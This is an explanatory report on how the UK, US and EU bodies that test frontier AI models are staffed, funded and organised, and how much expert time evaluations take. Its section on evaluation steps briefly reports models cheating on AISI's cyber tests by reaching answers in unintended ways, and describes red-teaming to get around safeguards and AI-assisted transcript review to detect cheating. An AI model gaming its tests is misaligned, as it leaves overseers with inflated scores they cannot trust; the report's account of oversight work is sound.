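# Regulatory capacity and the testing of frontier AI models: how agencies use scarce staff

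## Who tests frontier AI models for governments, and with how many people

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, so its intended use is a poor guide to the harm it could do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers test their frontier models before release. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test them too.

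An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, examines how much AI systems can help with cyber attacks, how well safety features prevent misuse, and whether systems could do AI research or copy themselves without human help. Evaluating a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment testing, and a bad result can still change the release.

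An oversight body is a public body that examines AI models, whether or not it has legal power over developers. Its capacity is how much evaluation work it can complete in a given period, which depends on its staff, their skills, its computing power and its access to models. These inputs are poor substitutes for one another. AISI, for example, has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources but still needs people who can design tests and interpret how models behave in them.

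### Bodies that ask and bodies that can compel

The UK, the US and the EU each have an oversight body for frontier models, and the three stand in quite different legal positions.

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no regulatory powers, and developers give it pre-deployment access voluntarily. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced its present name in February 2025, along with a new team on criminal misuse and a stronger focus on national security.

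Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, and older sources use those names. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

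NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI) sets out a mandate that rests on voluntary agreements with developers. Under these agreements, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes this position as weak because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. CAISSI also assesses foreign systems, and in 2026 it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, the centre needs staff and computing power to test one, but no agreement with the developer.

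The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that can compel providers to act. It enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Act's strictest model rules apply to systemic-risk models, a status it presumes from the amount of computing power used in training. Providers of these models have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, the AI Office relied for the first year on technical dialogues and information that providers sent it. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, did not change that date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

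*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's escalating powers. Under Article 91, the AI Office can send a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 allows it to require corrective measures, up to withdrawing a model from the European market. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

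These powers determine who decides whether an examination takes place, but they don't provide staff to carry it out. They also add work, because staff have to read the replies to requests for information. By October 2026 the EU had sent more than 30 such requests, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity, The New Indian Express reported. The powers don't always bring prompt access either. According to the same report, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders.

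### Staff and money

AISI is the largest of the three by most measures. It had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year, according to its website. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

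The government's Spending Review of June 2025 set aside £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, which would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. On 24 October 2026, shortly before the annual budget, the government promised another £120 million. It is hard to say how much this adds to capacity, because neither AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* nor Reid's article gives the period over which AISI will spend it. Spent in a single year, the money would nearly triple the budget. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, an increase of somewhat less than half. The money is also for more than testing. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* reports that the Treasury described it as going towards standards that guard against the technology's risks,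 so the whole sum should not be counted as wages for evaluators.

CAISI has a much smaller budget. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the money available in 2026 at about $15 million, because the centre can also draw half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

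The loan probably explains why published comparisons with the UK differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. At roughly $1.34 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, which is nearly nine times the appropriation alone and just under six times the appropriation plus the loan. Both ratios are about right, depending on whether the loan, which runs out after two years, is counted.

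A bill before the House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, though he withdrew an amendment for that amount and said nobody could yet know exactly what it would require. The centre's staff size can only be estimated indirectly. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people, and AISI puts its own staff at 250, so CAISI would have roughly 80 or fewer.

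The AI Office's staff is harder to count. Press reports in 2026 put it at anywhere from 35 to 145 people, mostly because they counted different groups of staff.

Published staff totals for the European AI Office cover all six of its units, several of which do no oversight and work on subjects such as robotics, health and "AI for societal good". The European Commission's *European AI Office* gives a total of more than 125, including administrative assistants, lawyers and economists. That number is old, since Transformer was already reporting it in autumn 2025, when the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. The New Indian Express's figure of around 125 in October 2026 is probably the same number repeated. The Commission gave a better figure in mid-2026, in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members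 of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes the reply as giving more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In August a Commission official gave a total of about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

The small numbers are for the safety unit, known internally as A3, which oversees the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people there in late July. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico, counted 37, and an outside researcher quoted in Dagens PS estimated about 35. All three figures are slightly below the Commission's "over 40", possibly because people left or because temporary staff were counted differently.

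Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined count of 71 people for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, which falls between the other two figures. This is the most useful figure for enforcement as a whole because it leaves out the units that promote AI and keeps the people who would run a legal case against a provider. Not all 71 are evaluators, and they have other duties because the Omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of AI systems whose provider built the underlying model.

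AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis, drawing on a Commission briefing the day before, reported that about 40 additional posts would open across the two enforcement units during 2027. The two reports may well describe the same recruitment, in which case most of the 38 had not started work when enforcement began. The 38 should therefore not be added to the 2026 total.

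| Body | Total staff | Technical or safety staff | Budget | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About 250 (August 2025; Transformer) | Over 100 technical (undated; AI Security Institute) | £66m per financial year; a further £120m announced October 2026, period not stated | None; access by agreement |
| CAISSI (US) | Roughly 80 or fewer (mid-2026; inferred from Transformer) | No figure | $10m for fiscal 2026; about $15m with the loan | None; voluntary agreements |
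| AI Office (EU) | Over 140 (mid-2026; Pisonero Hernández) | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit; 71 with the regulation unit (July 2026; Politis) | €46.5m (2025; period not stated; Transformer) | Since 2 August 2026: demand information, evaluate models, order measures, fine |

The rows are not strictly comparable. AISI's "technical" label refers to a person's skills, while the European figures refer to the unit a person works in. The €46.5 million is an estimate by the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. It may not be an annual sum, because the think tank compared it with AISI's initial £100 million.

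### What the bottleneck claim says

Many people who follow these bodies think they are too small. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models in the EU by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 in the two enforcement units, which now have 71. These targets may be sensible, but as Christoph and Transformer report them, neither comes with a count of the evaluations the extra staff would have to do. Without that count, it is hard to judge whether the current staff is too small for the work.

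The claim needs two quantities. One is the work that arrives. Suppose that in a year a body has M models to examine, tests each of them for R risks, and spends w staff-weeks on each test, a staff-week being one person's work for one week. The incoming work is then M × R × w. The other quantity is the time available, N × h, where N is the number of people qualified to do the tests and h is the number of weeks a year that each can give to them. There is a bottleneck when

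M × R × w > N × h.

As a hypothetical example, if all 36 people in the EU's safety unit were qualified evaluators who spent 40 weeks a year only on testing, they would supply 1,440 staff-weeks. If ten models arrived that year and the unit tested each for four risks, it would have 36 staff-weeks per test. That could be more than enough for an automated set of questions but far too little for a long expert study. This estimate overstates the time available, because the same people must also read providers' documents and keep up the technical dialogues. AISI's technical staff similarly carry out research and build testing tools alongside their evaluations.

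N is the hardest number to estimate from headcounts and budgets because it counts only people who can do a particular test. A specialist in cyber attacks cannot stand in for a biologist, so a body may have spare staff time for one risk and a backlog on another. More funding raises N only once additional qualified people have started work. The bottleneck claim, that evaluation work arrives faster than qualified staff can complete it, therefore has to be checked separately for each body and each kind of risk.

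## Why evaluators are hard to hire and keep

After an agency receives new funding for evaluators, officials have to authorise each post and set its pay. Candidates then have to meet the eligibility rules and pass selection and background checks, and new hires have to learn the work. The EU AI Office loses time or candidates at almost every step because it hires under the European Commission's general staff rules. AISI has avoided some of these losses through exemptions from normal British civil service rules.

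### Authorising the posts

The roughly 40 contract posts planned for the AI Office's enforcement units in 2027 are not yet certain. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), they depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, neither of which was final when the call opened. The Commission may also postpone or stop the recruitment. Candidates had to apply by 8 September 2026 with no guarantee that the posts would be created.

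Only some of the 40 would test models. The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but doesn't give a number for each. The technology specialists include project managers and forecasters as well as people who test models for dangerous behaviour.

Agencies can also use new posts for other work. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, complained that the 80 extra staff promised for the AI Act in December 2023 seemed to be spread across the whole AI Office, including its work on international coordination. A year after the promise, the office had about 85 staff, and by his count only around 30 worked on implementing the Act.

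### Pay

In September 2025, Transformer reported that recent AI Office job adverts offered salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts can earn.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base salaries at the AI Office with those at AISI, AI companies and METR, an independent organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own.

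| Employer | Technical roles | Legal roles | Policy roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000–175,000 | $58,000–101,000 | $49,000–74,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | No figure | No figure |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000; some above $724,000 | $199,000–290,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

In the technical column, the figures for the AI Office, AISI and the companies are for senior roles. The company figures come from the salary websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi and leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal. The table makes AI Office pay look somewhat worse than it is, because EU staff pay little tax and can receive expatriation and family allowances. Even so, the lowest AISI salary for a senior technical role is higher than the highest one at the AI Office.

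The AI Office does, however, pay lawyers and policy staff about as well as AISI or better. It pays less than AISI only for technical staff, because the Commission pays by grade while AISI pays technical staff far more than their colleagues. A general pay rise would therefore be an expensive way for the AI Office to attract evaluators. A supplement for technical roles would cost less, but András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, told Transformer that the Commission's pay scales leave little room for one.

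The contract posts planned for 2027 may not reach the top of the AI Office's pay range. The Joint Research Centre's *Project Officer, Artificial Intelligence Applied to Operations Management and Horizontal Activities* (2026) advertises a job in the Commission's research service with the same contract type and function group as the new technology specialists. It pays €4,449 to €6,444 a month, or roughly $63,000 to $91,000 a year at $1.18 to the euro.

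Long experience may not raise a starting salary much either. In a notice for a legal team leader at the AI Office, the European Commission (2025) asked for at least five years of legal experience, four of them leading or coordinating a team. An outside hire on a temporary contract would normally start at AD5, the entry grade for graduates, unless a recruitment competition in the same field had set another grade. The Commission could raise this to AD6 or AD7, and to AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances". These limits come from general rules for temporary staff, so they would also apply to an experienced evaluator hired on such a contract to lead a testing team.

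The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't match private pay either. Its *Director AISI* offers £100,000 to £162,500 for the institute's top job. At $1.34 to the pound, the maximum is about $218,000, near the bottom of METR's range for technical staff. Yet *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) finds that AISI has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. Its senior staff include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. A public body can apparently recruit such people without matching company salaries, but nobody has shown how large the pay gap can become before they stop applying.

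### Who may apply

AI Office staff must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job, and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test run by EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring* lists the same conditions for the office's first technology specialists in March 2024, so the conditions have not changed despite more than two years of hiring difficulty.

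The citizenship rule excludes, for example, an Indian or British researcher who already works in Paris. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or choose European cities with more AI work than Brussels, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

The effect of national balance on hiring is less certain. In a notice for a legal officer, the European Commission (2026) encourages applications from 14 member states with too few nationals among its staff, but it reserves no posts for them and promises to select on merit. Transformer nevertheless reports that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities has slowed hiring. Baneth doubts that any fixed requirement exists and suspects an unspoken political wish for a varied staff. Gardhouse and her co-authors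 also list national balance as an obstacle, but they rely on Transformer's article, so this is not independent evidence.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can recruit from a much larger pool. It tells applicants for many technical roles that it can work with nearly all nationalities, and in its adverts it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet the civil service's standard nationality requirements.

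### Selection and checks

The AI Office keeps expressions of interest in a database and searches it when a post opens. The best matches may then be invited to an interview, to the EPSO test if they haven't passed it, or to both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer. For temporary posts such as the legal team leader's, EU officials and people who have passed a formal EU recruitment competition have priority. The Commission can turn to outsiders only if none of them is the best fit.

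Hiring at the European AI Office takes months. The office advertised for its first technology specialists in March 2024, and recruitment was still under way that December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant when Transformer wrote about it nine months later. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The delay probably drives away the strongest candidates first, since they have the most other offers.

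AISI avoided much of this difficulty. UK law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, can grant temporary exceptions. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service struggles to recruit.

According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition if the roles and hiring process met agreed conditions. AISI had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the exemption. When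 the pilot went well, the Commission allowed it more of these appointments. The Commission is describing its own scheme, and it doesn't say how long AISI's hiring actually took.

Selected candidates must still pass checks. The Commission requires a medical examination and character references, and its conflict-of-interest rules may complicate hiring from the companies the AI Office supervises. AISI's adverts mention pre-employment checks. Work with classified material also requires security clearance, and candidates with other offers may not wait for it. It is not known how many evaluators either body loses this way.

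AISI has grown much faster than the AI Office. It had over 150 people in December 2024, according to Voss, and about 250 by August 2025. The AI Office took about a year and a half to grow from 85 to just over 140, the figure Pisonero Hernández reported in mid-2026. These totals include many people who don't test models. AISI's higher technical pay, wider hiring pool, faster hiring and London location all favour it, so the comparison can't show which matters most or how much the AI Office would gain by changing only one.

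### Why new money works slowly, and why people leave

A technology specialist who applied to the AI Office in September 2026 and started work in July 2027 would finish the nine-month probation period in April 2028. The first contract, for one year, would run out three months later. The specialist would do useful work during that year but would know only near the end of it whether the job was likely to continue.

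New evaluators also take up the time of experienced ones. Suppose that ten recruits each need one day a week of a colleague's help for six months. This would take about 52 staff-weeks, more than one evaluator can supply in a year at the 40 weeks assumed earlier. A hiring round can therefore reduce the amount of testing a small unit completes in the first months. Recruits need less help if they already know the tools. Some may already know Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, because several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note.

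Contract rules limit how long people can stay. Contract agents at the AI Office can work there for at most six years, and temporary agents for five. AISI can hire quickly by using exemptions, but the Civil Service Commission initially approves these for at most two years, according to a letter from its chair to the heads of government departments (Stuart, 2024). Some of the people AISI hires this way will therefore need an extension or a permanent post fairly soon.

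Oversight bodies also take staff from one another. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. Two is a small number, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way, from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit. Such moves leave the total number of public evaluators in Europe unchanged, but the body that loses an evaluator has to recruit again. National authorities are starting to compete as well. Germany's draft law to implement the AI Act provides for 100 full-time posts in its national body, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

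Agencies also lose staff to promotion. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* reports that AISI's former director became interim director general for AI in its parent department, which then advertised the permanent job at up to £174,000. Political decisions can also take staff away, as with the planned move of three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

### How many staff would be enough

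Voss based his target of more than 200 people for the AI Office's safety and compliance units on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission had promised 200 staff by the end of 2025 to enforce that law, and Voss argued that it should show the same ambition for AI. He also pointed to AISI's size, and expected the most advanced models to need most of the capacity because staff must cover every systemic risk. His argument about political priorities is reasonable, but he gives no estimate of the workload. Enforcing platform rules involves much less of the testing that frontier models need, so staffing for the Digital Services Act is weak evidence of how many people the AI Office needs.

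The target also predates the AI Omnibus, which gave the AI Office more to supervise. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office's authority now extends to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office is seeking 53 additional staff for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under supervision. Unlike Voss's number, this figure is tied to specific tasks, though most of them are not evaluations of frontier models.

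The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, reached similar totals. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the experts proposed 100 full-time staff for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. Voss had already published his figure of 200, so the experts may not have reached theirs independently.

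Pour Demain's target of 160 covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, and Christoph doesn't report how it was calculated. In the earlier example of ten models a year and four risks, 160 full-time testers would allow four people to work on each test for a full year. Pour Demain probably didn't have that in mind, so it must have allowed for a lot of legal and supervisory work, many more tests, or both. The target would also be hard to maintain. If all 160 were contract agents who stayed for the full six years, about 27 would leave each year, which is as many technology specialists as the Commission recruited in its two 2024 hiring rounds combined.

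Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, which has 30 staff and works almost entirely on risks from AI agents, systems that act on their own over long tasks. They argue that if METR needs 30 people for one part of the problem, the AI Office is unlikely to cover all of it with its current staff. The Commission's 2026 call names four main risk areas: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A team of METR's size for each would total 120 people, between the Code experts' 100 and Pour Demain's 160.

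METR is a better comparison than the Digital Services Act because it tests frontier models. But METR also does research and chooses its own projects, so its headcount reflects how many people it chose to employ, not the minimum a regulator needs. Four teams could share software and computing staff, which would lower the total, but a regulator may also need staff to build legal cases against companies, which METR doesn't have to do.

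None of these targets separates specialists from generalists. Generalists can increase testing capacity by taking over evaluators' other work. Under the 2026 call, for instance, operations specialists would sort incoming messages from providers and track deadlines. If an evaluator spends 20 of 40 working weeks on tests and colleagues take over half of the other work, testing time rises by 50 percent, to 30 weeks. Taking over all of the other work would double testing time to 40 weeks, and any further increase would require more evaluators. According to the Commission's reply to Parliament, the AI Office's safety unit is already strongest in cybersecurity, so the office may need more evaluators most in fields such as biology.

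## How much staff time one evaluation takes

The staffing targets for the AI Office do not include an estimate of how many staff-weeks one test takes. Published durations help only partly, because they are given in calendar weeks without the number of people working. An evaluation runs from obtaining access to writing up the results, and automation has shortened some steps far more than others.

### The steps of an evaluation

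Evaluators first need access to the right version of the model. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it alone would show how well its safeguards hold but not what the model could do without them. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI therefore asks for a second version trained only to be helpful, along with controls for switching safeguards off and a way to train the model further. AISI also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. In the US, CAISI reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

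Staff have to negotiate these terms, and software does little to speed that up. Security also takes time. AISI gives each company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and only people named on a list may see the material, so a colleague with a free week can't simply step in.

AISI does as much work as possible before the model arrives. Its staff design the experiments, have them reviewed and draft the report in advance, a practice known as preregistration. They leave open only the final prompts and settings, which depend on the model. Building the tests took thousands of hours, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (2024). For example, 5,000 hours would be about 135 staff-weeks at 37 hours a week. An agency can spread that time over every model it tests, as long as the tests stay useful.

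The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. Evaluators try different prompts and settings, train the model on similar tasks and look for ways around its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model do things such as browse the internet or manage files. They have to tune all this on one set of tasks and test on another, or the scores will come out too high.

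Elicitation can take a lot of expert time, and the amount is hard to predict. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Too little time on elicitation makes models look weaker than they are. In late 2024, the best scaffolding from outside developers raised the average success rate on a public set of software tasks by almost 40 percent over a minimal setup.

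Automation helps most with running the tests. In a question-and-answer test, a second AI model can grade the answers against a rubric, though experts have to write the rubric and check the grader's scores against their own. In a "capture the flag" test, an AI agent has to find hidden data in a target computer system, and software can score the attempt by checking whether the agent found it.

These tests still use a lot of computing power, because evaluators repeat each task to average out luck. *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper on a tool called optstop, uses a test of 200 items with ten repeats each, or 2,000 trials, as its typical case. The tool tracks the range in which the model's true score probably lies and ends a run early once that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports savings of between 57 and 97 percent of planned trials, which would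 leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000. AISI measured this on public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, not on long simulated cyber attacks. The tool saves computing power rather than expert time.

Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds. A model that completes an attack once in 100 attempts would fail ten attempts in a row about 90 percent of the time. optstop therefore collects more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1 percent.

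Expert red-teaming and human uplift studies still need people throughout. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or defeat its safeguards. This takes so much effort that AISI usually runs each scenario only once. A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Researchers have to find participants and design harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. AISI considers it impractical to run such a study for every risk.

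Staff used to check results by reading the transcripts. AISI's agent tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025). At one minute per page, reading 2,000 transcripts of 30 pages each would take 1,000 hours, or about 27 staff-weeks.

Someone still has to look at the transcripts, though, because a score can be too high or too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) warns that agent tests depend on a lot of software, any of which can have bugs. A model may also cheat by reaching the answer in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

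CAISI found it infeasible to read every transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Instead, several AI models check each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat and give a confidence score from 1 to 10, with reasons and message numbers. CAISI averages the scores, and in its published results it counted cases with an average of at least 5. This greatly shortens the search, but people still have to write the categories and interpret the detections. The similar method in *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 conference talk, also starts with experts defining what counts as success.

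Preregistration shortens the write-up because a draft already exists, but evaluators still have to work out what the test scores imply about risk. To judge whether a model's coding skill would help someone attack critical infrastructure, for example, they need to know how such an attack would unfold, and the details are often highly sensitive. Only people with both the subject knowledge and permission to see the material can do this work. AISI's research directors and outside advisers also review the evaluation.

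### Three tiers of testing

AISI's 2024 plan avoided doing all of this for every model. It had three testing tiers, each a level of evaluation depth.

| Tier | Work | Time | When AISI planned to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests, one to two weeks end to end | To find possible concerns quickly |
| 2: Standard | Manual elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant capability increase over the previous best models |
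| 3: Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks | After a large capability jump or concerning Tier 2 results |

The table gives the same length for Tiers 1 and 2, but the figures probably cover different work. AISI includes quality checks and reporting in the one to two weeks for Tier 1. For Tier 2 it mentions only the tests, so a full Tier 2 evaluation may take longer.

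Even without that extra time, the first two tiers would take two to four weeks if done one after the other. Executive Order 14409, a US order of June 2026, asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An agency that followed AISI's tiers in order could have almost no time left for a deep study, and would have to start it before the earlier results were in or finish it after that release. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of the model, but it didn't yet know how similar the two versions would have to be.

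It isn't clear whether AISI still uses these tiers. In 2024 it called them a pilot and a work in progress. No title or summary on its blog between then and late October 2026 mentions them. The methods listed in its 2025 trends report still range from automatically graded questions to human uplift studies, but they aren't grouped into tiers. So at the end of 2025 AISI still had some tests that take little staff time and others that take a lot, but it may have changed how it chooses between them.

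The workload depends heavily on what triggers a standard test. AISI compared each model with the previous best, so nearly every new leader in a dangerous field would need a standard test. A model slightly behind the leader might not, even if both were dangerous. AISI hoped to add fixed capability thresholds and to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them.

Screening can fail in two ways. If the automated tests are too easy, they will flag harmless models and waste the time of the staff who do the manual work. If they miss a dangerous capability (a false negative), no further test follows. The agency saves staff time, so nothing in its workload reveals the mistake. The developer may then release the model with safeguards too weak for what it can do. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

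In 2024, AISI described the reliability of screening as an open scientific question. Its later paper *Optimal stopping* reports that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate AI agents, especially newer ones. Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A screening test with a small budget is therefore most likely to underestimate the newer models, which matter most.

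### Why the workload grows

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the median leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks. If every leader lasted that long, there would be seven or eight new ones a year. A body that tested only the leaders, and spent two months studying each in depth, would have to start a new evaluation before it had finished the previous one. The total number of releases is higher, since many models never take the lead.

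A model can also need retesting after release. AISI lists major updates, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and new tools such as web search as possible reasons. An unchanged model can need retesting too, for example when somebody publishes better agent software or a new way around safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) confirms that the institute tests systems both before and after deployment.

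The tasks are also getting longer. In early 2023, models could complete cyber tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that would take an expert more than an hour, and AISI estimated that the length was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, it reported that the length was doubling faster than before.

Longer tasks take longer to run, produce longer transcripts, and require more expert time for human comparisons. If three experts each attempt 50 tasks, they need 25 hours in total at ten minutes a task, but 1,200 hours, or about 32 staff-weeks, at eight hours a task. AISI avoided some of this work in its cyber tests by asking experts to estimate how long the tasks would take. Estimates are quicker than timed attempts but probably less accurate.

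Models also outgrow the tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a simple model of how this happens. The amount that a test item helps to tell leading models apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have already been exposed to the item. The function φ is highest when difficulty and capability are equal. An item that every model solves is therefore nearly useless, as is one that every model fails, and exposure reduces the value of any item. The total value of a test is the weighted sum over its items. If that total halves, the variance of the random error in the scores becomes four times as large.

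Keeping a test useful requires new items near the limit of what models can do. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing these items rises faster and faster because fewer experts can do it. That is plausible, but they assume the accelerating cost in their model rather than derive it. Their evidence on the price of expert work also comes from micro1, a vendor in this market.

AISI's biology questions became less useful as models improved. PhD-level experts scored 38 percent on them. Models passed that level in early 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts, a score of about 61 percent. The questions could still separate stronger models from weaker ones, because even the best models got many wrong. But comparing models with experts no longer helped much in judging danger, since the leading models had all passed the expert score. To find out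 what such a model adds in practice, evaluators need harder tasks or studies with people, both of which take more expert time.

### How many models the agencies have tested

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. That is an average of about 14 a year since testing began in November 2023. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released.

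These totals don't show that the smaller American centre does more. AISI counts models while CAISI counts evaluations, and one model can have several. Evaluations can also differ greatly in depth. CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals using nine public benchmarks and one internal test, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026). Such a comparison needs far less expert work than a human uplift study, yet each could count as one evaluation. Dividing the totals by staff numbers would therefore give a misleading figure for the work per test.

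### An illustrative year for 40 evaluators

A hypothetical agency shows how these demands compete. It has 40 evaluators, slightly more than the total staff of the EU's safety unit. Each works 44 weeks a year and spends 60 percent of that time on testing, so together they provide 40 × 44 × 0.6 = 1,056 staff-weeks a year. The staff-week figures below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

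| Work | Models | Staff-weeks per model | Total staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Standard test | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Deep study | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| Left over | | | 56 |
| Available | | | 1,056 |

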